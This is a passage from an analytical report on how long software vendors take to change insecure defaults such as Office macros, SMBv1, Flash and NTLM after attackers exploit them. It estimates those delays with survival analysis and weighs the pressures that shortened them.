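This report dates the new default to October 2017 because that is when every edition stopped installing the server component, which both Buckeye and WannaCry had attacked. If the default also had to exclude the client, the date would be February 2023, almost six years after WannaCry.

The change is harder to date for computers already in use. Home and Pro computers received version 1709 in stages after October, and the 15 days began only once each computer had the update. Early 2018 is a reasonable estimate for Windows 10. Windows 7 never received the change.

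| Step | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First exploitation (start point A) | 31 March 2016 | Buckeye attacks a target in Hong Kong through an SMBv1 flaw |
| Mass exploitation (start point B) | 12 May 2017 | WannaCry outbreak begins |
| Commitment (end point 1) | 1 June 2017 | Pyle announces that the next major release will remove SMBv1 by default from many editions |
| New default (end point 2) | October 2017 | Windows 10 version 1709 ships without the SMBv1 server component |
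| Installed-base change (end point 3) | Early 2018 (estimate) | Windows removes unused SMBv1 from most existing Windows 10 Home and Pro computers |

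## 2000 to 2026: other defaults that changed faster or more slowly

The four main cases are well known partly because they were slow or costly, so they may make vendors look worse than they usually are. To check this, this section looks at nine other defaults. Vendors changed five of them within about a year of a widely reported wave of attacks. Three stayed on for much longer, and the ninth, NTLM, an old way of signing in to Windows computers over a network, was still on in December 2026.

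Few of these nine defaults have a well-documented first attack. Where an outbreak provides a date, the delay runs from mass exploitation (start point B) to the new default (end point 2).

### Outlook attachments after ILOVEYOU

The ILOVEYOU worm spread worldwide in May 2000 as a script attached to an email. When someone opened the attachment, the script used Outlook to send itself to the victim's contacts. Outlook let users open attached programs straight from a message and let other programs send mail through it without the user's approval.

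Microsoft announced a fix for the Love Bug within two weeks. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Releases Love Bug Fix* (2000), the update blocked several types of attachment, asked the user before another program could read the address book or send mail, and applied stricter security rules to messages. The update might affect users more than the worms had, according to the same article. Microsoft released it on 8 June (Microsoft 2000), three weeks late according to Computerworld's *Outlook patch ships* (2000).

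At first this protection was opt-in, because customers had to download it. Microsoft later included it in the second service pack for Office 2000, according to Indiana University's *What is the Microsoft Outlook E-mail Security Update?* Outlook 2002, which went on sale in 2001, was the first version to block attachments by default (Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* lists the versions that needed the download). The new default therefore came about a year after ILOVEYOU, not five weeks.

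Melissa had also mailed itself through Outlook, in March 1999, and Microsoft released a weaker attachment update that July, according to its *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update*. The delay would be more than two years if counted from Melissa.

### The Windows XP firewall after Blaster

Windows XP came with a firewall that could block connections the computer had not asked for, but Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004) confirms that it was off by default. On 11 August 2003 the Blaster worm began to spread through a coding flaw in a Windows service that accepted such connections. Microsoft had patched the flaw in mid-July, but many people had not installed the patch. A firewall would have protected them even without it.

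Three days later, Bekker (2003) reported in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* that new copies of XP would have the firewall on. The change shipped a year later, in August 2004, with Service Pack 2, a free update for existing users as well as new ones. Andersen and Abella (2004) described the new network protections in *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to the service pack. Manion and McDowell (2004) recommended the service pack to the public in a US-CERT alert, *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2*.

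Some programs stopped working properly. Virus Bulletin (2004) noted that these included several antivirus and firewall products, although their makers had had months to test them. In the same service pack that fixed one insecure default, Microsoft introduced another by turning on AutoPlay for USB drives.

### MongoDB and Memcached

The standard version of the database program MongoDB accepted connections from any network the server was attached to, with no password. Around the end of 2016, criminals began logging in to exposed databases, wiping them and leaving ransom notes. They hit more than 33,000 within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*.

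MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) explains that by May 2017 the developers had a test version that accepted connections only from the same computer unless the administrator chose otherwise. A second wave of ransom attacks struck in September, before the change was released. TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) reports that in November the company's founder was presenting the change as protection against such attacks. It reached ordinary users in version 3.6 at the end of the year.

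MongoDB could have acted sooner. Its official packages for the main Linux families had used the safer setting since version 2.6, according to MongoDB's documentation, so only people who installed the program some other way got the risky one. Van Scheppingen recalls that researchers at Saarland University had found about 40,000 open MongoDB servers some two years before the ransom notes appeared. The company knew of the danger but extended the safer setting to everyone only after the attacks.

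Memcached, a program that speeds up websites by keeping frequently used data in memory, changed its default within days. It could receive requests over UDP, a method of sending data that does not verify the sender. According to Memcached's advisory, an attacker stored a large item on an exposed server, then requested it with the return address forged to be the victim's. The server sent the item to the victim, who might never have used Memcached, and the traffic overwhelmed them.

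On 2 March 2018, *memcached UDP amplification attacks* (Böck, 2018) described reports of the attacks "in the past days" and noted that the developers had already switched UDP off by default. A mailing-list exchange that includes *New Active Exploit* (Satchell, 2018) dates the change to about 27 February. The change was easy, according to the developers' note that Satchell quoted, because UDP had been popular years earlier but the note's author knew of few recent users. Böck thought the developers should also have made the program accept connections only from the same computer, as MongoDB had.

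### Zoom meetings in the first lockdowns

In March 2020, as schools and offices moved their meetings to Zoom, strangers began joining calls to harass participants. Anyone with a meeting's number could enter unless the host had set a password or turned on the waiting room, where the host admits guests one at a time.

On 3 April, only weeks after the intrusions became news, Zoom (2020) emailed its customers that passwords and waiting rooms would be on by default from 5 April. According to a progress report dated 15 April (Zoom, 2020), free users and single subscribers got both defaults, while schools had waiting rooms on and required a password to join a meeting. The report does not list larger business accounts, whose administrators chose their own settings. From 9 May free users could no longer hold a meeting without a password, according to Engadget, which thought the changes came too late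 for many teachers and businesses.

### ActiveX controls in Office

ActiveX controls are small programs inside a document, such as a clickable button or a form. Office used to ask users whether to enable them, which left the decision to whoever opened the file, much as the macro warnings did.

In September 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio would disable ActiveX controls by default, starting with Office 2024 that October. Microsoft 365 subscribers got the change from April 2025. Microsoft's support page says users can neither create ActiveX objects nor interact with existing ones unless they turn the controls back on in the settings. No single outbreak made ActiveX in Office notorious, so there is no good date from which to measure how long the change took.

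### Public access to Amazon S3

Amazon S3 stores companies' files in containers called buckets. Owners have repeatedly exposed private data by unknowingly making buckets public. In 2018 Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides such mistakes.

AWS first turned the setting on only for buckets that people created by hand on its website. Buckets created by scripts and other programs did not get it by default until April 2023. AWS had announced this change on 13 December 2022 (*Advanced Notice*, 2022), and according to AWS (2023), the rollout began on 5 April and had reached every region by 28 April. AWS also turned off access control lists, an older way of sharing files that could expose them too.

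Existing buckets kept their old settings. S3 is a weaker example of an insecure default than the others because new buckets were always private until their owners opened them. The default lacked a safeguard against a common mistake.

The delay in the table starts in 2018, when AWS first offered the setting. AWS evidently knew by then that customers were exposing data by accident, so the true delay is probably longer than four years.

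### RC4 in Windows sign-in

Windows networks mostly use Kerberos, a system in which a central server, the domain controller, gives users tickets for the services they want to use. The domain controller encrypts each ticket with a key derived from the service's password. An attacker with any ordinary account on the network can request a ticket, copy it to another computer and try millions of passwords until one decrypts it. This is much quicker if the ticket is encrypted with RC4, an old encryption method.

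RC4 stayed on by default in many networks to support older systems, as Microsoft explained when it announced its plan to end this. Microsoft changed the default in three steps in 2026. According to Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4*, the January updates protected no one until administrators turned on the new behaviour. The April updates switched domain controllers to the stronger AES method for every account whose administrator had not chosen a method (Microsoft's *Second deployment phase for Kerberos RC4 hardening begins* (2026)). Administrators could reverse this until July, when Microsoft removed the option to log RC4 use without restricting it. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) calls enforcement the only supported behaviour from then on.

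The change is complete, but how long it took is uncertain, because attackers request these tickets quietly once they are inside a network and no attack like WannaCry marks when the technique became common.

### NTLM, still on

NTLM is older than Kerberos in Windows, and Windows falls back on it when Kerberos fails. The server sends the user's computer a random number, and the computer returns a value calculated from that number and a scrambled form of the password, called a hash. NTLM's design allows two attacks. Someone who steals the hash can sign in without knowing the password. An attacker can also pose as a server, pass the real server's number to the victim and use the victim's reply to sign in.

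NTLM has been in Windows since 1993. It is still used as a fallback for old systems and applications, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Microsoft deprecated NTLM in June 2024, according to *Advancing Windows security* (Gewida, 2026), which announced on 29 January 2026 that the next major version of Windows Server and the matching Windows client would block NTLM over the network by default. Administrators will be able to turn it back on.

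That version is still in testing. Hartig's *Windows Server 2028 Preview* (2026) dates the first public preview under that name to 17 November 2026. The next day, Windows Forum's *Windows NTLM Hardening in 2026* (2026) reported that network NTLM would remain enabled in current versions until a later change.

Microsoft has meanwhile restricted parts of NTLM:

- NTLMv1, the oldest version, no longer works in Windows 11 24H2 and Windows Server 2025. Some Wi-Fi and VPN connections still used credentials derived from it, and since 13 October 2026 Windows has blocked automatic sign-in with these on computers without a protection called Credential Guard, according to Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025).
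- Since 10 November 2026, Windows clients have offered to sign their NTLM messages, which makes it harder for an attacker to misuse a victim's reply. IT之家's *Windows NTLM安全机制调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that some applications had been using an older kind of "signature" that was only 16 bytes of filler with no real protection. Servers will reject unsigned connections by default from May 2027.

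Microsoft later told customers that versions of Windows already on sale will keep NTLM on, and that the date for turning it off in new versions could change. Customers' most common obstacles were old applications and devices that supported only NTLM, and administrators' fear of causing an outage. Several companies had cut their use of NTLM by more than 90%, but only a few had blocked it completely.

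Microsoft calls NTLM a leading route for attacks behind real breaches but does not date the first breach. The table counts from June 2024, when Microsoft deprecated NTLM, because that date is certain, although exploitation began much earlier.

### The delays

| Insecure default | Start of the count | New default | Delay | Existing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached accepts UDP | Late February 2018 | About 27 February 2018 | Days | After upgrading |
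| Zoom meetings open without a password | March 2020 | 5 April 2020 | Weeks | Same day, for the accounts covered |
| MongoDB open to the network | End of 2016 | End of 2017 | About 1 year | After upgrading |
| Windows XP firewall off | 11 August 2003 | August 2004 | 1 year | After installing Service Pack 2 |
| Outlook opens risky attachments | May 2000 | 2001 | About 1 year | Optional download from June 2000 |
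| Amazon S3 buckets without the public-access block | 2018 (AWS offers the block) | April 2023 | More than 4 years | Not changed |
| ActiveX on in Office | No clear date | October 2024 | Unknown | From April 2025 for subscribers |
| RC4 on in Windows sign-in | No clear date | April 2026 | Unknown | April 2026, through updates |
| NTLM on in Windows | June 2024 (deprecation) | None yet | More than 2 years 5 months (censored) | No change planned for current versions |

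NTLM is the only default here that has not yet changed. New Windows computers still come with it on, so its figure is a minimum. The S3 figure, whose end date is certain, is also a minimum because its count starts too late.

### Cloud services and installed software

These cases do not show that cloud services change their defaults sooner than installed programs, even though a cloud vendor can alter a setting for everyone without shipping anything. Zoom took weeks, but AWS took more than four years to extend an existing setting to all new buckets. Among the installed programs, Memcached changed in days and NTLM has not changed at all. The sample has only two cloud services, and their times are too far apart for an average to be meaningful.

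Central control could matter more for existing users. Zoom's new defaults applied at once to the accounts it chose, whereas people running MongoDB or Memcached on their own servers had to upgrade to get theirs. But AWS, which controls every bucket, did not change the existing ones. Some customers make buckets public deliberately, for example to publish files, and restricting those buckets would have broken their websites.

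Automatic updates also blur the distinction. Microsoft changed the RC4 default on its customers' own servers through an ordinary monthly update. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, turned off UDP for Memcached in three releases that people were already using, according to Ubuntu's *memcached should disable UDP by default*. People who bought Office 2024 outright got the safer ActiveX setting six months before subscribers did, even though Microsoft updates subscribers' software all the time. ThreatDown saw this as typical of Microsoft's caution. Subscribers probably had more documents that relied on the old setting, while buyers of a new version were readier for changes.

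How Microsoft classifies a problem may matter more than where the software runs. It treated the RC4 default and the weak NTLM signatures as vulnerabilities, gave each a CVE number and changed them on existing computers through updates. It treats NTLM as a whole as a deprecated feature, so existing computers will keep it. These are only three decisions by one company, but they suggest that the old argument about whether an insecure default counts as a vulnerability has practical consequences.

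### How the choice of cases distorts the picture

These cases are not a random sample. Fast changes are easy to find because the attack and the new default often appear in the same news story, but no journalist connects a minor attack to a setting that the vendor quietly changes six years later. The sample also omits defaults that vendors made safe before anyone attacked them, because there is no attack from which to measure the delay, and risky defaults that are still on but that few people have written about. Omitting the first group makes vendors look slower than they are, and omitting the second makes them look faster. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

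Averaging only the cases with clear start dates would make vendors look too fast. All five fast cases have an outbreak to count from, but none of the four slow ones does. This is probably because a sudden outbreak provides a clear date and gives the vendor a reason to act, while steady abuse over years does neither. Of the four main cases, Office macros had both a dramatic outbreak and a very long delay, which is one reason to keep it in the sample even though it is an outlier.

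Microsoft also made five of the nine products here and three of the four in the main cases, so the results may reflect how one company weighs old customers against security more than how software vendors in general do. Its decisions are not independent of each other either, since the changes to RC4 and NTLM are both part of its effort to modernise sign-in.

The next version of Windows Server will make the counting harder still. Holwerda (2026), in *Windows Server 2028 enters public preview with hardened Server Core by default*, explains that administrators have so far had to secure a new server themselves. In the preview, hundreds of security settings are on by default in Server Core, the edition without the usual desktop. Counting each setting separately would add hundreds of changes to the sample, but they all result from one decision.

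A fairer sample would list every default that attackers were known to be abusing in some past year and track each one from then on, whether or not it became famous. Until someone compiles such a list, the thirteen cases are better evidence of how widely the delays vary than of how long a typical delay is.

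## The base rate that the delays give

In the four main cases, the median delay from first exploitation to the new default was 6.5 years. The median delay from mass exploitation was 1.2 years. Both figures are imprecise because each comes from only four delays, which range from months to decades.

The table below combines the dates from the four case histories. Where a history gives only a month, the calculation uses the middle of that month. It uses mid-2005 for AutoRun's first exploitation, which the history dates to "about 2005", and mid-February 2018 for SMBv1's installed-base change, which the history dates to "early 2018". The Flash column uses Chrome's dates so that Flash does not count twice.

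| Delay in years | Macros | AutoRun | Flash (Chrome) | SMBv1 | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exploitation to commitment | 26.5 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| First exploitation to new default | 26.9 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| First exploitation to installed-base change | 27.4 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Mass exploitation to commitment | 22.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
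| Mass exploitation to new default | 23.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Mass exploitation to installed-base change | 23.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four delays multiplied together. One very long delay affects it much less than it affects the ordinary average. That average is 10.4 years from first exploitation to new default, which is longer than three of the four delays. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, that data on waiting times usually contain many early events and a few late ones, so researchers rarely report the mean.

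### Why the two starting points disagree

Counting from mass exploitation shortens the macro delay by less than four years, to 23.3 years. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* gives a figure between the two, "closer to 25" years. The same change shortens the other three delays by more than two thirds.

Flash's delay changes the most when measured from mass exploitation, falling from 8.8 years to 1.6, but its date of mass exploitation is the least certain of the four. If the 2008 attacks count as mass exploitation, the Flash delay is 8.8 years from either starting point, and the median delay from mass exploitation rises from 1.2 years to 4.8.

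Vendors have usually shipped a safer default within a year of publicly committing to one. In all four cases, the change came four to ten months after the commitment, although the vendors had taken anywhere from 14 months to 26 years after first exploitation to make that commitment. Adobe was slower, giving more than three years' notice before it stopped distributing Flash, and Microsoft has not yet shipped the NTLM change it announced in January 2026.

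### A constant chance per year

In the simplest model, an unchanged default is equally likely to change in any year, however long attackers have been exploiting it. The hazard rate is then the number of changes divided by the total time the defaults stayed unchanged. The four delays, measured from first exploitation, total 41.5 years, so the rate is 4/41.5, or about 0.096 per year.

Under this model, the chance that a default changes within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.096*t*). That is 9% within one year, 38% within five and 62% within ten.

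Macros account for 27 of the 41.5 case-years. Without them, the rate is three changes in 14.6 case-years, or 0.21 a year, and the chance of a change within one year rises to 19%. Macros still belong in the estimate, because nobody knows in advance which default will take decades to change.

The constant rate fits the four delays fairly well. For four defaults that change at this rate, the expected delays are about 2.6, 6, 11 and 22 years, from shortest to longest. The actual delays were 1.5, 4.3, 8.8 and 26.9 years.

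### How much four cases can tell

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering guide to estimating how often parts fail, includes multipliers that turn an average waiting time into an uncertainty interval. For four events, the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 3.67 times the average. The average wait here is 10.4 years, so the interval is about 4 to 38 years, which puts the chance of a change within one year between 3% and 22%.

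These multipliers are exact only for certain tests that stop after a fixed time, so they are approximate here. They also assume a random sample, which the famous cases are not, so the true uncertainty is larger. According to NIST, precision depends mainly on the number of failures, here changed defaults, and improves with its square root. An interval about half as wide would require about 16 changed defaults.

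The best single estimate of the rate leaves out the uncertainty about it, but that matters little for short forecasts. A Bayesian calculation includes this uncertainty by starting from a prior, an initial view of how likely each rate is, and updating it with the data. With a prior that favours no particular time scale, the chance of a change within one year is still 9%, while the chance within ten years falls from 62% to 58%. Choosing the prior takes judgement, which NIST lists among the method's drawbacks.

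Even with only four cases, the top of the interval is about one in five, so a vendor is unlikely to change a default in the first year after attackers begin to exploit it.

### Defaults that have not changed yet

NTLM is a censored case because its default had not changed by December 2026, 2.5 years after its deprecation. Leaving it out would discard evidence of a long delay, and counting it as changed then would understate the delay.

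The Kaplan-Meier method avoids both mistakes. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A case with no change yet counts for as long as it was observed, then drops out of the calculation without counting as a change. At each change, the method calculates the fraction of remaining cases that stayed the same, and it multiplies these fractions together.

The table applies the method to the four main cases, timed from first exploitation, together with NTLM.

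| Years | What happens | Defaults still in the count just before | Fraction that stays unchanged | Estimated share still unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | SMBv1 changes | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 2.5 | NTLM leaves the count, unchanged | 4 | No change | 80% |
| 4.3 | AutoRun changes | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 8.8 | Flash changes | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 26.9 | Macros change | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The median delay, the point at which the share of defaults still unchanged falls to half or below, is now 8.8 years. It was 6.5 years without NTLM, and would have been 4.3 years if NTLM had counted as changed at 2.5 years. In a sample this small, one censored case can shift the median by years.

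NTLM's true delay from first exploitation is much longer than 2.5 years, but this does not affect the median. If NTLM stayed in the count past 8.8 years, the share would fall to 80%, 60% and then 40%, still dropping below half when Flash changed.

A censored case also lowers the hazard rate, because it adds time but no change. Including NTLM gives four changes in 44 case-years, or 0.091 a year instead of 0.096. According to Clark and colleagues, the method is valid only if censoring carries no information about what happens later. NTLM meets this condition reasonably well because its count stops at today's date, which doesn't depend on Microsoft's plans.

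### Adding the wider sample

The nine other defaults can be compared with the main four only if the delay is measured from mass exploitation. ActiveX and RC4 have no start date, so excluding them leaves eleven cases. Only a minimum delay is known for Amazon S3 and NTLM, so the calculation treats both as censored cases.

| Time since mass exploitation | Defaults that changed | Share still unchanged | Share without S3 and NTLM |
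|---|---|---|---|
| Within about a month | Memcached, Zoom | 82% | 78% |
| Within 9 months | SMBv1, AutoRun | 64% | 56% |
| About 1 year | Windows XP firewall, MongoDB, Outlook | 36% | 22% |
| 19 months | Flash in Chrome | 27% | 11% |
| 23.3 years | Office macros | 0% | 0% |

The median is about one year with or without the censored cases, close to the 1.2 years from the four main cases alone. But including the censored cases raises the estimated share of defaults still unchanged after two years from 11% to 27%. The exact minimum for S3 makes no difference, because no default in the sample changed between 19 months and 23 years.

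If ActiveX and RC4 both took longer than two years, including them would raise the share of defaults still unchanged after two years to 38%. The median would stay at about one year.

The true median would exceed two years, though, if the sample missed just six defaults that vendors had left on for more than two years after an outbreak. It could plausibly have missed that many, because such cases are harder to find than quick changes. Other defaults lack the dates that the calculation needs. Ducklin mentions that in February 2022, the same week Microsoft announced the macro block, the company decided to turn off links that let people install App Bundles, a type of software package, straight from a web page. The table can't include that decision without the date of an outbreak.

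### Three of the four cases come from one company

The interval of 3% to 22% is too narrow if the macro, AutoRun and SMBv1 delays mostly reflect Microsoft's own habits, because the four cases then contain less information than cases from four separate companies would.

In the wider sample, the median delay from mass exploitation is about one year for both the six Microsoft defaults and the five from other vendors. The groups are tiny, but the delay does not seem to be specific to Microsoft.

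The longest delay, for Office macros, may be an outlier. No other vendor in the sample took decades, and the next slowest, Amazon, took more than four years. The macro delay may reflect how much businesses depend on Office rather than how long software changes take in general.

Counting one company's choices separately can also distort the rate. Microsoft left Office on a Mac out of its macro block as part of one decision about macros, so counting it as a separate default would give macros too much weight. If it were counted separately, as exploited since 1995, it would add 31 case-years without a change and cut the rate measured from first exploitation from 0.096 to 0.055 a year.

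### Disputed dates

Some start dates are firm. Kaspersky's *Year 1995* also dates the Concept virus to August 1995 and reports that it spread worldwide in a month. New evidence could still move AutoRun's start date later and SMBv1's earlier.

The next table recalculates the delay from first exploitation to new default with one date changed at a time.

| Change to the dates | Median delay (years) | Chance of a change within one year |
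|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 9% |
| AutoRun exploitation starts in May 2007 | 5.6 | 10% |
| Flash exploitation starts with the MySpace worm of July 2006 | 7.4 | 9% |
| Flash changes when Adobe stops distributing it | 8.5 | 8% |
| SMBv1 exploitation starts in April 2017, without Buckeye | 6.5 | 9% |
| SMBv1 changes when Windows 11 Home drops the client in 2023 | 7.8 | 8% |
| Macros change with the strict default in Word 2000 | 4.1 | 19% |

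None of the disputed start dates moves the yearly chance by more than about one percentage point. The median is less stable but stays between 5.6 and 8.5 years in every row except the last, which sets aside the rule for rollbacks and counts the safer Word default that Microsoft later dropped. Counting that default makes vendors look about twice as fast.

When delays are measured from mass exploitation, the Flash date is still the weak point in the estimate. Moving it to 2008 lowers the yearly chance of a change in the four main cases from 14% to 11%, but it affects the median much more.

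### Does the chance stay the same every year?

A constant hazard rate fits the delays measured from first exploitation, but it fits those measured from mass exploitation badly. From mass exploitation, the eleven cases include nine known changes in about 36 case-years, which gives a rate of 0.25 a year and a 22% chance of a change within one year. At that rate, two or three of the eleven defaults would be expected to change in the first year, but seven did.

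Splitting the time at two years describes the delays better. In the first two years after an outbreak, vendors made eight changes in about 12 case-years, or a 49% chance per year. After that, they made one change in about 24 case-years, or a 4% chance per year.

A falling rate is common in other fields. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients recovering from surgery, whose risk of death is highest at first and then declines. For software, one explanation is that public pressure on the vendor fades once an outbreak leaves the news.

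The yearly rate of change can also fall because some defaults are easier to change than others. Suppose that 50 defaults each have an 80% chance of changing in any year, and another 50, which customers depend on, each have a 4% chance. In the first year, 42 of the 100 change. About 17% of the rest change in the second year, and about 7% of those remaining change in the third, because nearly all the easy ones have already changed. The rate for the whole group falls even though no individual default has become harder to change.

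Eleven cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but the forecast depends on it. Another outbreak could restore a high chance of change if pressure fades, but may achieve little if the remaining defaults are the ones that are hard to change.

The high chance in the first two years is based on eight changes by five vendors, though it is probably high partly because quick changes are easier to find. The 4% chance after that is based on one change, the macro block. Using NIST's multipliers, the 95% interval for the 4% figure is 0.1% to 21%.

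## Which pressures shortened the delays

Vendors changed defaults fastest when few customers would miss the old setting. Other pressures helped, but not reliably. Microsoft took years to block Office macros by default, despite an outbreak, attack data, criticism and a government warning.

### Seven pressures in four cases

The table shows when or in what form each pressure appeared. Customer resistance discourages vendors from adopting a safer default, while the other six pressures encourage it. The Flash column uses Chrome's dates.

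| Pressure | Office macros | AutoRun | Flash in Chrome | SMBv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass outbreak | Melissa, March 1999 | Conficker, January 2009 | Attacks after the Hacking Team leak, July 2015 | WannaCry, May 2017 |
| Vendor's published data on attacks | March 2016 | April 2009 | None | None |
| Ready replacement | None for most macros | Opening the drive by hand | HTML5 | SMB2, since Windows Vista |
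| Platform owner able to overrule the maker | No | No | Google | No |
| Press and researcher criticism | Years of requests from security companies | From 2006 | July 2015 | Mainly Microsoft's own Ned Pyle, September 2016 |
| Government action | US alert, June 2016 | US alert, January 2009 | US alert, May 2008 | US advice to disable it, January 2017 |
| Customers who resisted | Companies that ran on macros | Makers of USB devices and their software | Game developers | Owners and makers of old devices |
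| **New default** | July 2022 | October 2009 | February 2017 | October 2017 |
| **Delay from outbreak** | 23 years 4 months | 9 months | 1 year 7 months | 5 months |

All four cases had an outbreak, critics, a government warning and customers who objected, so the presence of these pressures alone can't explain why one delay lasted 23 years and another five months. The cases differ in whether a replacement existed, whether another company could act, and how much customers stood to lose. Four cases are too few to separate these influences statistically, so the best available test is to ask what the vendor would probably have done without each pressure.

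### Outbreaks

Nine of the defaults in the two samples are linked to an outbreak with a known date, and vendors changed seven of them within about a year of the outbreak. Zoom is the clearest example of an outbreak causing the change, because it already offered passwords and waiting rooms but turned them on by default only after strangers began to disrupt meetings. The Blaster worm also seems to have prompted a change, since Microsoft announced the new firewall default three days after the worm appeared.

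AutoRun is a less certain example. Microsoft said it made the change because infections were rising, and Windows 7 was close to release. Without Conficker, the company might have kept the old setting in Windows 7, and the next version did not go on sale until 2012.

The SMBv1 and Flash defaults would very probably have changed even without WannaCry and the Hacking Team leak. Microsoft had been trying to get rid of SMBv1 for four years before WannaCry, and Google announced its first limits on Flash a month before the leak.

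Melissa is evidence against the idea that outbreaks lead to safer defaults. It was as dramatic as any of the other outbreaks, but Microsoft could respond without changing how Word treated macros. The company sent customers instructions and released an Outlook update for attachments to address how the virus spread. A vendor that can block the route a virus took has less reason to switch off the feature the virus used.

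### Data on attacks and data on use

Microsoft had good figures on AutoRun, which probably led it to change the default in XP and Vista sooner, since its malware team considered the comparison with Windows 7 pivotal.

But good figures on attacks were not enough to make Microsoft change its macro default quickly. In March 2016 it reported that nearly all the Office-targeted threats it detected in companies used macros, yet it did not change the default for six more years.

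Attack data measure the harm a default does, but a vendor also needs usage data to estimate how many customers will complain about a change. Windows removed the SMBv1 client only from Home and Pro computers that weren't using it, and Chrome used its engagement score in a similar but less precise way for Flash. Neither Microsoft nor Google published infection figures to justify its change. Microsoft had no comparable way to tell which Office users needed macros in files from the internet, or at least it didn't use one in 2022.

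### A ready replacement

Google probably could not have restricted Flash until HTML5 let browsers play video without it. SMB2 was equally important to the end of SMBv1. Macros had no such substitute, because companies that had built their accounts on them would have had to rebuild those accounts.

A replacement alone doesn't bring a quick change, though. Windows has had Kerberos, the successor to NTLM, since Windows 2000, and NTLM is still on. SMB2 existed for about a decade before Microsoft stopped installing all of SMBv1. Excel 4.0 macros stayed on until 2021, although Excel had offered VBA since the 1990s. The old feature remains useful until customers retire the devices and files that depend on it.

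### A company that can overrule the maker

Only Flash had a platform owner separate from its maker. Without Google and the other browser makers, most people would have waited almost four more years for the change, until Adobe stopped distributing the player.

Google, however, took more than eight years after Chrome's release in September 2008 to make the browser ask before running Flash, though it could have done so at any time. It also shipped Flash inside Chrome and needed popular sites to work. A platform owner can change a default without the software maker's consent, but it risks losing its own customers.

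In the other three cases Microsoft owned both the feature and the platform, so only Microsoft could change the setting for everyone. Administrators could change it only for their own organisations.

### Critics

Security companies spent years asking Microsoft for a version of Office without macros, and Microsoft refused. Bruce Schneier publicised a call to remove AutoRun in 2006, three years before Microsoft restricted it. In 2015, Alex Stamos of Facebook demanded an end date for Flash. Adobe named one two years later, citing the maturity of open standards.

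Criticism may work better when it defends a decision the vendor has already made. Security specialists objected loudly after Microsoft withdrew the macro block in 2022, and two weeks after confirming the rollback, Microsoft announced that the block would return. Microsoft may have meant to restore it all along, but by then it had made a public promise that people could hold it to.

### Customers who object

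Customer resistance best explains the longest delay. Microsoft shipped a strict macro setting with Word 2000 in 1999 and later abandoned it. It also told Excel customers with broken spreadsheets to lower their security level. If businesses had depended less on macros, Microsoft would probably have kept the strict setting, and the delay would have been closer to four years than 27.

The quick changes fit this explanation too. Memcached's developers knew of few people who still needed UDP and turned it off within days. Microsoft restricted the little-used Excel 4.0 macros by default three months after introducing an option to do so.

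Customers objected in the cases of Flash and SMBv1, yet both changed within 20 months of the outbreak, which is evidence against blaming long delays on customer resistance. Google and Microsoft handled the objections by letting existing users keep the old feature for a while. Resistance also seems to delay the decision to make a change more than the work of making it. The vendors in the four main cases shipped their changes within ten months of committing to them, whether or not customers complained.

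### Does publicity speed up patches?

Economists have measured how publicity affects vendors, but only for patches. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published security flaws, to estimate how public disclosure changes a vendor's chance of releasing a patch. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports a similar effect, with vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to patch at any given moment after disclosure.

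In an invented example, a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw is secret, so half of such flaws would have a patch after about 35 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 4.7%, half would have one after about 15 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source developers were quicker than closed-source vendors. Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC handled. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after telling the vendor, so the deadline may have sped up their response. The researchers suggested other reasons, such as CERT/CC's stronger communication with vendors and the value of its analysis.

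The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data that the researchers made available for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those reported privately. The post suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first, which would hide any benefit of publicity.

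The blogger fitted a Cox model, a standard method for analyzing waiting times that can include flaws not yet patched. He concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a later version of the model, with most of the difference among minor flaws. He called the quality of the first model "very poor".

The blogger may also have misread the direction of the result. In a Cox model of time to patch, a positive coefficient normally means that patches come sooner. His model has positive coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors, which fits the original study. But the average effect for private reports is also positive, and he reads that as a longer wait. Unless the data label the two groups the other way round, private reports led to faster patches in his model, as in the raw curve. The reanalysis is therefore weak support for the original finding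 and may contradict it.

The original result remains the best estimate, but because disclosure was not random, it depends on separating the effect of publicity from differences in the kinds of flaw that become public.

### Deadlines

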